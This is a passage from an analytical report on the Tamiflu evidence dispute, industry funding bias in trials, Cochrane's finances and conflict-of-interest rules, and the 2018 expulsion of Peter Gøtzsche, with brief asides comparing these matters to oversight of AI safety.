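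The following January, another team published a rival analysis in the Lancet, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015). It used individual patient records from nine Roche trials, covering 4,328 people. The table shows the main results for adults side by side. The ratios compare Tamiflu with placebo, so a figure below 1 means fewer events on Tamiflu.

| Outcome | Cochrane review, 2014 | Dobson and colleagues, 2015 |
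|---|---|---|
| Relief of symptoms | About half a day sooner | 25.2 hours sooner with confirmed influenza; 17.8 hours sooner in all patients |
| Hospital admission | 0.92 (0.57 to 1.50) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.81) with confirmed influenza |
| Chest complications | 0.55 (0.33 to 0.99), unverified pneumonia | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.75), complications needing antibiotics, with confirmed influenza |
| Nausea | 1.57 (1.14 to 2.15) | 1.60 (1.29 to 1.99) |
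| Vomiting | 2.43 (1.75 to 3.38) | 2.43 (1.83 to 3.23) |
| Psychiatric events | 1.80 (1.05 to 3.08) in prevention trials | No effect in treatment trials |

The two teams agree on more than their argument suggests. Their figures for nausea and vomiting are nearly identical, and the Cochrane team estimated that one extra person vomits for every 22 treated. Their results on psychiatric events don't contradict each other because they come from different kinds of trial. Their estimates for pneumonia and chest complications are also close, but they interpreted them differently. Dobson and colleagues concluded that Tamiflu reduces complications. The Cochrane team would not call its result robust, citing the lack of any definition of pneumonia and the small number of cases, 66 among 4,452 people.

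The main disagreement is over hospital admissions, and much of it comes from which patients each team counted. Dobson and colleagues counted only patients whose tests confirmed influenza. A drug against the influenza virus shouldn't help people with other infections, so including them dilutes any benefit. The Cochrane team counted everyone who had entered the trials. This is closer to the question doctors face, because they usually prescribe the drug before they know whether a patient has influenza. It is also statistically safer. Investigators established who was infected only after randomisation, partly from antibodies. If the drug reduces the antibody response, some infected patients on Tamiflu would be classed as uninfected, and the patients classed as infected in the drug and placebo groups would no longer be comparable.

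The figures from Kaiser and colleagues allow a rough check on how much this choice matters. Among patients without influenza, 1.9% of those on the drug were admitted to hospital, against 1.7% of those on placebo. If these patients were split between drug and placebo in about the same proportion as the infected ones, including them raises the ratio for admissions from 0.39 to about 0.63, nearly halfway to Cochrane's 0.92. The rest of the gap is presumably due to the different sets of trials and to chance, which matters more because admissions were so rare.

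Cochrane's result for hospital admissions was also easy to misread. The confidence interval runs from a 43% fall to a 50% rise, so the trials left open whether Tamiflu keeps people out of hospital. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Tamiflu spat* (2014) reported that the review had found the drug "ineffective" at reducing admissions. Roche objected that the team had asked for patient-level data from 77 trials and then used only summary tables from 20 study reports. Roche was right that individual records allow more precise analysis, but that analysis could not make up for the trials' lack of a definition of pneumonia.

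Roche funded the Lancet analysis through the Multiparty Group for Advice on Science (MUGAS). CEBM (2015), a page by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, reproduces the authors' statement that the grant was unrestricted and that neither Roche nor MUGAS had a role in the analysis or the decision to publish. Roche did supply the data and answer questions about it. Outsourcing-Pharma's *MUGAS-funded Tamiflu analysis included fewer studies than Cochrane review* (2015) reports that five Roche "informants" took part in MUGAS and that three Cochrane members declined invitations to join.

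The Cochrane side also had competing interests. Jefferson had been an expert witness in a lawsuit about the drug and had earlier worked as a consultant for Roche. In *Oseltamivir for influenza*, a letter disputing the Lancet results, Jones, Hama and Del Mar (2015) declare that Rokuro Hama had written two books on the harms of Tamiflu and of fever-reducing drugs and had given opinions or testimony in 14 cases of adverse reactions.

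The funding therefore doesn't settle who was right, and a 2011 reanalysis suggests that it doesn't fully explain the result on complications. *Oseltamivir and Risk of Lower Respiratory Tract Complications*, an independent reanalysis of 11 trials by Hernán and Lipsitch, found 28% fewer complications needing antibiotics among all patients and 37% fewer among those with confirmed influenza. Both reductions were well below the 55% that Roche's authors had reported. The reanalysis still depended on the trials' records of complications, so the Cochrane team's objection applies to it as well.

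Policy hardly changed after the review. A timeline kept by CEBM, whose director co-wrote the review, records that the CDC continued to recommend the drug and that NICE thought the review unlikely to change its guidance. England's chief medical officer rejected the findings as not applicable. This objection had some merit, because the trials had mostly enrolled healthy people with mild illness, while governments had bought the drug for a pandemic. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* concluded in 2016 that no randomised trials could settle the effect on severe illness, and recommended stockpiling based on observational studies. A known weakness of those studies is that patients who die early have less time to receive the drug, which can make it look as if the drug prevented deaths.

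### Does company funding change the results?

One drug can't show how common these problems are. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of research methods, looked for a general pattern in papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies funded in other ways. Two assessors selected the papers and extracted the data. The review covers 75 papers, which together compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

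Company-sponsored studies were more likely to report results in favour of the sponsor's product, with a risk ratio of 1.27. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Conclusions also matched results less often in company-funded studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had examined this. The reviewers could not say how much larger the reported effects were because, as Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes, the 19 papers that looked at the size of effects did so in ways too different to pool.

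Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard risk-of-bias checks could not explain the difference. A company's published trials can pass all of these checks even if the company compares its product with a weak rival, chooses a dose that favors its product or leaves a disappointing trial unpublished. The difference could also arise innocently, if companies pay for trials of products they already have good reason to expect will work. The review can't fully separate these explanations, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random.

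If a grading body automatically penalized company funding, which the Alzheimer's reviewers did not do, it would lower the grades of unbiased trials along with biased ones. But a reviewer who checks only how each trial was conducted will probably miss part of the problem.

### What changed, and who forced it

Much of the reform of trial registration came before the Tamiflu dispute. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that companies had registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for most drug trials beyond the earliest stage and required summary results to be posted for many of them. Scandals over other drugs had created pressure for these reforms. A 2004 lawsuit, for example, led GlaxoSmithKline to agree to post details of all its clinical trials online. Registration would have helped with the missing Tamiflu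 trials, but registry entries provide only summaries.

European regulators went further. In November 2010 the European Medicines Agency announced that it intended to release study reports routinely after deciding on a drug. Two Danish researchers had challenged an earlier refusal through the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, and won. The agency adopted a policy of publishing the reports itself in October 2014, six months after the Tamiflu review, and released the first ones two years later. The Tamiflu campaign was therefore one of several sources of pressure. The policy covered new applications, so it did little for drugs already on the market, and a regulator can publish only what companies have given it.

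Journals have found it harder to open up the data behind trials. *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* (Naudet et al., 2021) argued that the leading editors' data-sharing policy was inadequate because authors had to state a plan for sharing, but nobody made sure they carried it out.

Roche and GlaxoSmithKline released the Tamiflu and zanamivir reports after years of public embarrassment, apparently without a legal order. Cochrane had no power to compel them, but it had a government commission, a journal willing to publish private letters, and reviewers who kept asking, a combination few reviews will have.

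The extra pages also changed how the reviewers judged the trials, even though the trials had not changed since the 1990s. CEBM quotes the conclusion of *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials* (2014): "As information increased in the document, this increased our assessment of bias." In 2006 Cochrane's reviewers had access only to published summaries of most of the trials, so they had assessed the summaries rather than the trials. A body that graded AI safeguards from system cards alone would be in the same position.

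## Who pays for Cochrane and who may write its reviews

Cochrane refuses money from companies with a stake in its reviews, so Roche had no funding to withdraw when the Tamiflu reviewers pressed it for data. Cochrane depends instead on governments and subscribers, and governments can also withdraw their funding. A British agency ended its core funding for Cochrane in 2023, and Germany's health ministry plans to end its support for the German branch after 2027.

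Company money can also reach a review through its authors, as speaking fees, research grants or shares. Cochrane therefore has rules about who may write a review as well as who may pay for one.

### The ban on commercial sponsorship

Cochrane wrote its first conflict-of-interest policy in 2003 and revised it in 2006, 2014 and 2020. *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) sets out the version that took effect on 14 October 2020. No company with a financial interest in a topic may fund or produce a review of it. This rule covers any company that makes, develops or distributes the treatment under review or a treatment it is compared with. The groups that edit reviews may not take money from any company with an interest in their area of medicine.

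Governments and charities may fund a Cochrane review. The authors must name these funders and explain their role, and the funders may not interfere with the review's design, conduct or publication. A charity doesn't qualify if a company provides all its money and controls how it is spent. Cochrane's policy gives the example of the Foundation for a Smokefree World, which a tobacco company funded.

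Macbeth and colleagues explicitly exclude government departments and non-profit medical insurers from their definition of a commercial organisation with a financial interest. Yet many of these bodies pay for the drugs that Cochrane reviews. An Italian regional government helped fund the Alzheimer's review, and Italy's regions run the health services that would have to buy the antibodies. Nothing suggests that this influenced the result. But a health service saves money when reviewers find that an expensive drug barely works, just as the manufacturer earns money when they find the opposite. The two interests aren't equal, since a government also gains from healthier citizens, but Cochrane's only protection against a government's financial interest is the rule on interference.

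### Living on subscriptions

Cochrane's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 reports income of £10.52 million and spending of £10.60 million. After a small loss on exchange rates, Cochrane had a deficit of £128,000 for the year, compared with a surplus of £330,000 in 2023. The trustees approved these accounts in July 2025. They had a draft of the 2025 accounts by spring 2026, according to Cochrane's *Governing Board update April 2026* (2026).

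The treasurer showed members where the money came from at Cochrane's *Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025).

| Source of income, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties from the Cochrane Library | £7,045,000 | 67% |
| Events | £1,199,000 | 11% |
| Other publications | £653,000 | 6% |
| Other products, such as review software and courses | £559,000 | 5% |
| Reviews that outside clients commission | £514,000 | 5% |
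| Bank interest and other income | £399,000 | 4% |
| Trusts and grants | £151,000 | 1% |

The publisher Wiley sells licences to the Cochrane Library, the online collection of Cochrane's reviews, and pays Cochrane a royalty. In 2024 Wiley sold £11.73 million of licences, and Cochrane received about 60% of that. Grants brought in less than half as much as bank interest. Most of the events income came from one conference in Prague, so this income will probably vary a lot from year to year.

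These accounts leave out much of the cost of producing the reviews. Cochrane's groups belong to universities, hospitals and similar institutions, and must raise their own money, mostly from governments. The trustees estimate this funding at £10 million to £15 million a year, but they base the estimate on past reports, so it may not fully reflect the British cut. Many authors also pay for their own time, which the trustees say would cost tens of millions of pounds a year at commercial rates.

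Cochrane's central spending and group funding came to roughly £74,000 to £91,000 per review in 2024, based on a total of £20.6 million to £25.6 million and 280 new and updated reviews. The equivalent for 2023, when it published 410, was £47,000 to £60,000. These figures overstate the cost of the reviews themselves because some of the money went on conferences, training and translation. But they leave out the authors' unpaid work, which may well be worth more than everything else. A body for AI safety that couldn't find volunteers would have to pay for that work as well.

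### The tension with open access

Cochrane wants everyone to be able to read its reviews as soon as they appear. More than 3 billion people already can, because their country either has an access agreement or is one of the more than 100 low- and middle-income countries where access is free. Others need a subscription or must wait 12 months.

Ending the wait would help patients and doctors, but it would also remove the main reason to buy a licence. Many journals solve this problem by charging authors to publish. Cochrane has rejected that model as inequitable, and it would also be strange to charge people who often write reviews unpaid. In January 2024, Cochrane's Governing Board instead approved a plan to persuade more countries to pay for access for their whole population. If the plan works, Cochrane will probably depend less on individual libraries and more on governments.

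The trustees have set aside £3 million, equal to about five months of royalties from the Library, to protect Cochrane during the change. They also warn of the more immediate danger that Wiley could end its contract early if Cochrane fails to deliver a steady supply of reviews. Subscription income depends more on government money than it appears to in the accounts, because Wiley has fewer reviews to sell if governments stop paying the groups that help to produce them.

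At the annual meeting, the treasurer put the impact of AI at the top of his list of financial challenges. One likely reason is that readers who can get evidence summaries from a chatbot have less need to subscribe.

### The British withdrawal

Until 2023, Cochrane's review groups did much of the work of producing a review. Each group covered one area of medicine, such as oral health. Its staff helped authors with the search and the methods, and its editors decided whether the review was good enough to publish. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the British agency that commissioned the Tamiflu update, paid for the core staff of the UK groups. It ended this funding in March 2023, and 19 of the 52 groups closed.

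In *Can Cochrane's new CEO save the sinking ship?*, Peter Gøtzsche, a co-founder whom Cochrane expelled in 2018, describes how the NIHR withdrew its funding. The agency announced a large cut in April 2021 and said four months later that the funding would stop altogether, which gave the groups about 19 months to prepare. Gøtzsche says the NIHR complained that Cochrane's reviews were of poor scientific quality. He quotes a warning that "your reviews will be garbage" if garbage goes into them.

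Gøtzsche is hostile to Cochrane and has argued for years that its standards fell under the managers who expelled him, so he has every reason to put a complaint about quality first. The complaint is still plausible, since the 2006 Tamiflu review relied on a company analysis that nobody had checked. But the decision may not have been about quality alone, because a funder that pays the same groups year after year may also want to spend the money differently.

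Cochrane agreed on a new structure in early 2022, before the money ran out. In Cochrane's *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements* for 2023, the trustees presented it as a way to keep the organisation viable and focused on global health problems. It has three main parts:

- A central editorial service judges the reviews. It became fully operational in 2023 and has handled all new submissions since May 2024.
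- Thematic groups decide which topics deserve a review and help to produce and spread the results. Cochrane began with seven and launched five more in September 2024.
- Evidence synthesis units are research teams that write reviews across several topics. Five of them started work in September 2024.

Cochrane counted 30 of the old review groups as still active in 2023 and 28 in 2024, but they now support authors and advise the central service, which makes the editorial decisions. This makes editorial decisions more independent, because under the old arrangement the editors who judged a review often belonged to the group that had spent months helping its authors.

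The new service quickly became a bottleneck. It received 645 submissions in 2023 and 468 in 2024, but reached only 451 final decisions in 2024. The number of published reviews and updates rose from 343 in 2022 to 410 in 2023, then fell by almost a third to 280 in 2024. The trustees credited the rise to the successful transfer of work to the central service, and a year later they blamed the fall mainly on that service's workload. The later explanation is easier to believe because it fits the backlog. Cochrane spent about £254,000 more on the service in 2024 to clear that backlog.

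Centralising also changed who had a say in Cochrane's decisions. At the end of 2023, Cochrane closed its Council, which it had created in 2016 to represent the groups. Formal membership fell by 22% that year, from 13,883 to 10,825. Cochrane relies on volunteers, so it should find out why. The loss of British funding may have contributed, but there could be other reasons.

Rebuilding what an agency funded takes much longer than ending the funding. In October 2025, two and a half years after the funding ended, Cochrane's leaders agreed that the UK needed more people and more skill in evidence synthesis. Two researchers from the oral health group have since presented the Governing Board with plans for a new British centre at the University of Manchester.

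### The German withdrawal

Germany's Cochrane centre opened in Freiburg in 1998 and relied for years on short-term project grants. In November 2017 AWMF (2017), the umbrella organisation of Germany's medical societies, welcomed the health ministry's decision to secure the centre's existence. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Sauberes Wissen für die Medizin* reported soon afterwards that the ministry would pay a new Cochrane foundation €1 million a year for at least ten years. Hermann Gröhe, the health minister at the time, said that the country needed independent research to keep re-examining medical knowledge.

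On 29 September 2026 the ministry confirmed that it would let the funding lapse at the end of 2027, which gives the foundation about 15 months to find other funders. The foundation will lose just over €1 million a year, most of its budget, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ende der BMG-Förderung* (2026). The foundation says the ministry cited changed circumstances and budget constraints. The ministry added that the decision was not a judgement on the foundation's work, which it called successful.

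The budget argument for ending the grant is weak. The government's draft health budget for 2027 is €14.33 billion, €7.43 billion less than in 2026, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Deutlich weniger Geld für den Gesundheitsetat* (2026). The cut is severe, but the foundation receives only about one euro in every 14,000 of that budget. Ending the grant also saves nothing in 2027, because the ministry will keep paying through that year.

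Stadler reported in *Bund streicht renommierter Cochrane-Stiftung die Förderung* that Nina Warken decided to cut the funding in her last days as health minister, before she left office in July, and he described experts as baffled. DEGAM, the German society for general practice, sharply criticised the plan in its statement *Cochrane Deutschland*, arguing in the subtitle that those who want evidence must also fund it. The foundation doesn't seem to have expected the news. In Cochrane Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2025*, its directors wrote that they looked to the coming year with confidence because demand for reliable evidence was growing.

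If the payments began in 2018, the decision looks less dramatic, because the ministry will have paid for the ten years it promised and then declined to renew. A long grant protects an organisation while it lasts, but it sets a date on which a single minister can end the funding without having to explain much.

Neither government is known to have stopped paying because it disliked a particular finding. The NIHR had even commissioned the Tamiflu review, which embarrassed the British government over its stockpile. But an organisation with one large funder, as the German foundation had in its ministry, is vulnerable whatever the funder's motives. Cochrane's central office has many subscribers and would survive losing any one of them, although it reaches them all through a single publisher.

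### Which authors Cochrane accepts

The 2014 policy required a majority of a review's authors to have no relevant financial conflicts. Since October 2020, at least two-thirds must have none, including the first and last authors. In medical papers, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior person in charge.

A payment of any size from a company that makes, develops or distributes one of the treatments gives an author a conflict, even if the payment was for something else. A neurologist who took a fee from Eisai for a talk about an unrelated drug would have a conflict in a review of lecanemab. The table lists the rules for the most common kinds of interest.

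| The author's interest | What Cochrane allows |
|---|---|
| A job with a company that has a stake in the topic, now or within the look-back period | May not be an author |
| Ownership of such a company, or a relevant patent | May not be an author |
| Speaking or consulting fees, paid travel, research funding, shares or royalties | May not be first or last author, and counts towards the permitted third |
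| A leading part in a trial that a company controlled | The same, and may not assess that trial |
| Company money paid to the author's employer, which the author can't use or control | Must declare it, but it is not a conflict |
| Published opinions, clinical work, or ties to a campaigning group | Must declare them, but they don't prevent authorship |

Some evidence supports the absence of a minimum, though it may look excessive. *Pharma-Zuwendungen* (Ehrhardt-Joswig, 2026) reports that a new Cochrane review found signs that gifts and payments from drug companies can influence what doctors prescribe. The headline is about whether sandwiches lead to more prescriptions. This evidence is indirect, because prescribing a drug differs from reviewing trials of it, and a reviewer works with colleagues under a published protocol.

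The move from a majority to two-thirds has a limited effect because many teams are small. In a team of eight, for example, six authors must now be free of conflicts, whereas the old rule required five.

| Authors on the team | Most who could have conflicts, 2014 rule | Most who can have conflicts, 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 |

The new proportion changes nothing for teams of four or six. The rule about the first and last authors matters more for these teams, since it keeps people with company ties out of the two most influential positions. In a team of two, that rule excludes them altogether.

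The look-back period starts 36 months before the team registers the review's title and runs until publication. If a team registers its title on 1 June 2025, a doctor who left a job at the manufacturer in May 2022 could be the first author, but one who left in July 2022 could not be an author at all. The rule is stricter for people who join after the team has published its protocol. They must have had no relevant financial conflict in the previous 36 months, which stops a team from adding a company consultant late in the review. A similar look-back would presumably exclude many AI researchers, who often move between companies and universities.

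### The bar on grading one's own study

The people who know a treatment best have often run trials of it. Cochrane lets them help write the review but bars them from decisions that could favour their own work. An author who was involved in an eligible trial may not set the review's criteria for including studies, decide whether that trial qualifies, extract its data, judge its risk of bias or apply GRADE to it.

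The rule on GRADE ratings is hard to follow because each rating covers a whole body of evidence, not a single trial. The safest reading is that a review author who worked on a trial should stay out of the rating for every outcome to which that trial contributed data.

Macbeth and colleagues also distinguish between industry-controlled and industry-supported studies. In an industry-controlled study, the company pays, decides at least part of the design, and controls the analysis and reporting. In an industry-supported study, the company provides money or materials such as the drug, but independent researchers keep complete control. A review author who helped run an industry-controlled study has a conflict and can't be the review's first or last author, but involvement in an industry-supported study doesn't by itself prevent someone from leading the review. Doctors who only treated patients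 at one of the trial's sites usually don't count as involved.

This distinction is sensible because it depends on who could have changed the result. But the wording bars authors only from assessing their own trials, not a competitor's. It would let a researcher who ran a trial of lecanemab rate the risk of bias in a trial of donanemab, though that researcher would have almost as much reason to be unfair.

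### Are the rules strict enough?

The simplest criticism of Cochrane is that it still accepts authors with company money. Gøtzsche and other insiders wanted to exclude them completely. Cochrane's policy says that reviews should come from people free of commercial conflicts, but it allows up to a third of a team to have them. In the trustees' report for 2023, Cochrane described its information as "free from commercial sponsorship and other conflicts of interest." That is a fair description of its rules on sponsorship, but it overstates its rules on other conflicts.

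Cochrane responds that its rules are stricter than those of many journals. It forbids some kinds of funding and limits the number of authors with conflicts, while many journals only ask authors to disclose them. It also tightened its rules in 2020, and editors now face stricter ones than authors. Editors may have no relevant financial conflicts, and those already in post when the policy began had until October 2025 to give theirs up. Until then, they could not approve reviews that touched on their interests. Cochrane is right that it is stricter than many journals, but the norm it compares itself with is fairly lenient.

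A complete ban could exclude most of the people who understand the trials in a small specialty, because they may have worked with the manufacturer at some point. Cochrane's compromise lets a team consult them but doesn't let them lead. I find this reasonable for a drug with few specialists, but harder to justify for a common disease, where a team could find plenty of people without such ties.

The policy is weaker on payments to employers. If a company gives a university department a large grant that a professor's colleague controls, the professor has to declare the money but has no conflict under the policy, even though the professor's job may depend on it. The treatment of shares is also unclear. Macbeth and colleagues exclude anyone who "fully or partially owns" a company with a stake in the topic, but they list shares among the interests that a minority of authors may have. A shareholder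 is a part-owner, so somebody has to decide how large a holding disqualifies an author.

Enforcement depends heavily on authors remembering all their interests and declaring them honestly. They fill in a form at the start of the project, every year after that, and again just before publication. Cochrane's integrity editors and a conflict-of-interest panel deal with doubtful cases. An editor also checks the declarations of staff and core volunteers in Cochrane's groups, and Cochrane publishes them. These steps help with declared interests, but finding undeclared ones requires searching other sources, such as the public registers of payments to doctors that some countries keep.

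Cochrane has also relaxed its rules on when authors must declare their interests. In 2020 it asked for the first declaration when a team registered its title, before the work began. In the accounts for 2024, the trustees say that authors declare their interests when they submit the protocol, or when they submit the finished review if they published the protocol elsewhere. If an editor learns only from the finished review's declaration that the first author had a consulting contract, the editor can reject the review, but that author has already influenced the decisions in it.

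Non-financial interests are the hardest to handle. Authors must declare relevant opinions they have published in journals, in the press or on social media, and any membership of an organisation with a political or ideological position on the topic. None of these interests can disqualify them from a review. The rule also creates odd differences between people with similar loyalties. A doctor paid by a manufacturer to testify in court has a financial conflict, while one who testified against it for a patient may have only an opinion to declare.

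Excluding everyone with a known opinion would remove many of the people who have read the evidence closely, including some who have found errors in it. Disclosure is probably the best available rule, but it leaves colleagues and editors with the hard work of arguing with a committed author, as Cochrane's leaders found with Gøtzsche in 2018.

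## The 2018 expulsion and resignations at Cochrane

Peter Gøtzsche, the Danish physician who co-founded Cochrane, ran its Nordic centre in Copenhagen from the start. In September 2018 Cochrane's Governing Board voted to expel him. Four board members resigned in protest and two others stepped down, so a board of 13 shrank to six in under two weeks. Gøtzsche says Cochrane was punishing dissent, while the Board says it was dealing with years of bad conduct.

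Hilda Bastian, another co-founder, published a detailed timeline of the conflict on her blog, Statistically Funny (2018). She discloses that she clashed with Gøtzsche over breast screening in about 2002, worked with him as recently as 2013, and parted ways with Cochrane over open access. She largely sides with Cochrane, but she links to many of her source documents and to several writers who disagree with her, so readers can check much of her account.

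### Who could speak for Cochrane

A Cochrane centre trained reviewers and promoted systematic reviews in its region. It used Cochrane's name and logo but ran its own affairs, and the Danish government funded the one in Copenhagen. Outsiders often mistook the centres for branches of Cochrane, and their directors gained considerable authority from the association.

Mark Wilson, a British journalist, became Cochrane's chief executive in November 2012 with instructions to strengthen the central organisation. Gøtzsche blames him for most of what followed. But Bastian points out that a strategic review had recommended in 2009 that Cochrane hold the heads of its groups and centres to account.

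The argument over who could speak for Cochrane escalated in January 2014, when Gøtzsche cited the Nordic centre's research on antidepressants in the Danish newspaper Politiken and concluded that people would be far better off without any psychotropic drugs on the market. Danish psychiatrists asked Cochrane's mental health groups what they thought. Cochrane's leaders replied that the views were Gøtzsche's own, and asked him not to attach Cochrane's name to them in future. The Board then decided to write a spokesperson policy. According to Undark's *‘Evidence-Based Medicine’ and the Expulsion of Peter Gøtzsche*, the policy requires people to make clear whether they are speaking for Cochrane or for themselves.

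In 2016, with the policy already in place, Gøtzsche used the centre's letterhead to complain to the European Medicines Agency about its handling of evidence on HPV vaccines, and journalists asked Cochrane whether the complaint was official. Cochrane told him that he had breached the policy, but acknowledged that it needed to be more explicit and amended it.

Even the amended version left members confused. One later asked why it would be wrong to request missing trial data on Cochrane letterhead, since authors ought to make such requests. Another asked what people should do if a Cochrane group was their only employer. Cochrane's general answer was that people should state in what capacity they were writing.

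Gøtzsche and the central office were also fighting over money and control. In 2015 Cochrane took charge of a software team it had been funding in Copenhagen, and Gøtzsche tried unsuccessfully to get compensation for his centre. In 2016 Wilson drafted an agreement that would have made centre directors more accountable to the central office, and Gøtzsche opposed the draft. He then stood for the Board as a critic of the leadership and won the most votes of 11 candidates.

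Bastian thinks the loss of money and autonomy was a major cause of the final break. It probably contributed, but Gøtzsche's objections to Cochrane's policies predated it. In *Can Cochrane's new CEO save the sinking ship?*, he says he fought for 17 years to get industry money out of Cochrane, and describes campaigning against company-funded reviews in the early 2000s.

### The critique of the HPV vaccine review

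Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes cervical cancer. In May 2018 Cochrane published a review of 26 studies, concluding that HPV vaccines protect against cervical lesions that can become cancerous. On 27 July, Gøtzsche, Lars Jørgensen and Tom Jefferson, who had led the Tamiflu review, published a critique in BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine. According to Chemistry World, they wrote that the review had missed nearly half of the eligible trials and that biased reporting and trial designs had influenced it. Jefferson said he had warned Cochrane in 2016 about missing trials. As with Tamiflu, the critics had collected regulatory documents and distrusted the published articles.

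Cochrane's editors asked for a list of the missing trials, and the critics refused to provide one, according to Bastian. On 3 September the editors published their answer, which Gøtzsche says ran to 30 pages. They agreed the review needed an update but said it wasn't urgent, because the conclusion would not change. The critics replied with new objections and admitted some errors of their own. In October the editors of the journal that had published the critique decided it needed corrections.

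Paul Garner of the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine defended the review. He told Chemistry World that a good reviewer looks for bias and then judges whether it makes a difference to the results, and that the critics had skipped the second step. Garner's criticism is fair when applied to the findings on protection against lesions. Missing trials could matter more for rare harms, which reviewers can detect only with very large numbers of patients. Gøtzsche says the review left out more than 25,000 patients. His group later published its own review, which he says found an increase in serious neurological harms. Bastian has criticised that review's methods as high-risk.

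Bastian found in February 2020 that the critique still had no formal correction. Cochrane had also not updated its review or added a note about the problems its own editors had found. Anyone who read only one of the two papers would have missed the known faults in it.

### What the lawyer found

The Board had hired a lawyer before the critique appeared. Cochrane received three complaints about Gøtzsche in March 2018. Cochrane (2018) described two complaints from that period in its written answers to members that October. One physician objected to a letter Gøtzsche had sent on the centre's letterhead, and another objected to a report Gøtzsche had written on the same letterhead as an expert witness in a criminal trial.

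Gøtzsche responded to the complaints with serious allegations against a senior manager, evidently Wilson. He had opposed an independent review, but on 13 June the Board accepted its lawyers' advice to commission one. A senior barrister began work on 2 July. These dates come from the Board's statement to Cochrane's annual meeting, which Marks reproduces in *Peter Gøtzsche’s Expulsion Triggers Mass Resignation*. They support the Board's claim that the HPV critique did not start the process.

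The barrister's preliminary report arrived just before the Board met on 13 September. The Board told members that the report "completely exonerated" the manager and "did not exonerate" Gøtzsche. In *Cochrane Admitted Guilt for Defamation*, Gøtzsche claims that the report exonerated him, and quotes the barrister as doubting whether it would be fair to censure him. A critical commentary quoted in Trip Database's *Updates from 17/09/2018* (2018) said the barrister found no breach of the spokesperson policy and recommended no discipline.

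The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a lawyer can decline to clear someone without recommending a punishment. But members who heard only that the report "did not exonerate" Gøtzsche could easily have assumed it condemned him. Bastian read the confidential report and says it dealt with three specific issues and came to many conclusions. She thinks the events it describes show that relations had broken down irretrievably. Nobody quotes a passage where the barrister recommends expulsion, so the Board seems to have made that judgement itself.

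### The votes

The twelve board members other than Gøtzsche voted on 13 September. Eleven found that he had breached the trustees' code of conduct, and one abstained. Six voted to expel him, five voted against, and one abstained.

So at least four of the five who opposed the expulsion agreed he had broken the code. They seem to have objected mainly to the penalty. Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues (2018), the four who resigned, called it "disproportionate" and wrote that expelling "inconvenient members" went against Cochrane's ethos. They said the Board expected its members to defend every decision in public, which they could not do in good conscience.

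Each side described the count to its own advantage. In the Nordic Cochrane Centre's open letter *A moral governance crisis* (2018), Gøtzsche complained that a minority of the Board, six of 13, had expelled him. He was counting himself, although he had no vote in his own case. The co-chairs rejected this in Cochrane's *Letter to Board of EBM Netzwerk* (2018), writing that "the majority of Trustees" had supported the expulsion. The six were half of the other 12 members, and a majority only of the 11 who voted for or against. The co-chairs also wrote that four members had disagreed, but five had voted against.

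The resignations upset the required balance between elected and appointed Board members. The co-chairs, Koster and Burton, announced that two appointed members, Rae Lamb and Catherine Marshall, had volunteered to step down to restore it. Gøtzsche had seven days to respond in writing. On 25 September the six remaining Board members voted unanimously to end his membership of Cochrane, his seat on the Board and his post as director of the Nordic centre.

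Hawkes (2018) reported in *Cochrane board confirms dismissal of director at appeal* that only members who had voted to expel Gøtzsche were left to decide his appeal. That is true only if the two members who stepped down were the fifth who had opposed his expulsion and the one who had abstained. Even if they weren't, at least four of the remaining six had voted to expel him, so his appeal had little chance of succeeding.

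In *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments* (2018), Jos Verbeek, who edited Cochrane's review group on work and health, saw "an element of the absurd" in Cochrane claiming to dismiss a director, Gøtzsche, whom the Danish government paid. Cochrane could still withdraw its name, however, and this proved important. Gøtzsche tried to take the centre out of Cochrane on 28 September. The hospital that housed it later ended his employment, reportedly because he could not run a Cochrane centre after Cochrane had expelled him.

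### Misconduct or dissent?

The Board told the annual meeting on 17 September that its decision was "not about freedom of speech" or anyone's right to criticise a Cochrane review. In its final statement, Cochrane (2018) cited a pattern of disruptive behaviour over several years and said that Gøtzsche had repeatedly presented his own views as Cochrane's.

There is good evidence for at least part of this. In 2015 Gøtzsche wrote in the BMJ that people had suggested to him that Cochrane's editors were protecting psychiatry's "guild interests", and he later apologised. He says he never received a warning about his behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the repeated requests that Bastian records, unless he means that requests about Cochrane's name were not warnings about behaviour. Other accusations are harder to assess because the Board kept the details confidential.

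The Board's claim that the HPV critique was a separate matter is less convincing. The Board itself stated that the trustees reviewed all the material about the paper before they voted, and Gøtzsche says that "HPV" appears 48 times in a transcript of the meeting. Bastian concludes that the relationship was already beyond repair in June and that the critique made things worse, which fits the dates. But the motion would have failed if one supporter had voted against it, so even a small effect of the critique could have decided the vote.

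Experts outside the Board also disagreed. KQED's *Turmoil Erupts Over Expulsion of Vaccine Critic from Leading Medical Group* quotes John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher, who wanted people with unpopular views to get every chance to defend them. The psychiatrist Allen Frances replied that Gøtzsche was free to hold extreme opinions but had no right to use Cochrane's reputation for neutrality when presenting them. Frances's distinction is sound, but it more clearly justifies taking away a letterhead or a directorship than ending someone's membership.

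In his open letter, Gøtzsche also wrote that the central executive team brought finished proposals to the Board, which could do little except vote yes or no. He objected to the team's constant talk of "brand", "products" and "business", and said that his proposal to ban review authors who received company money had made no progress in a year.

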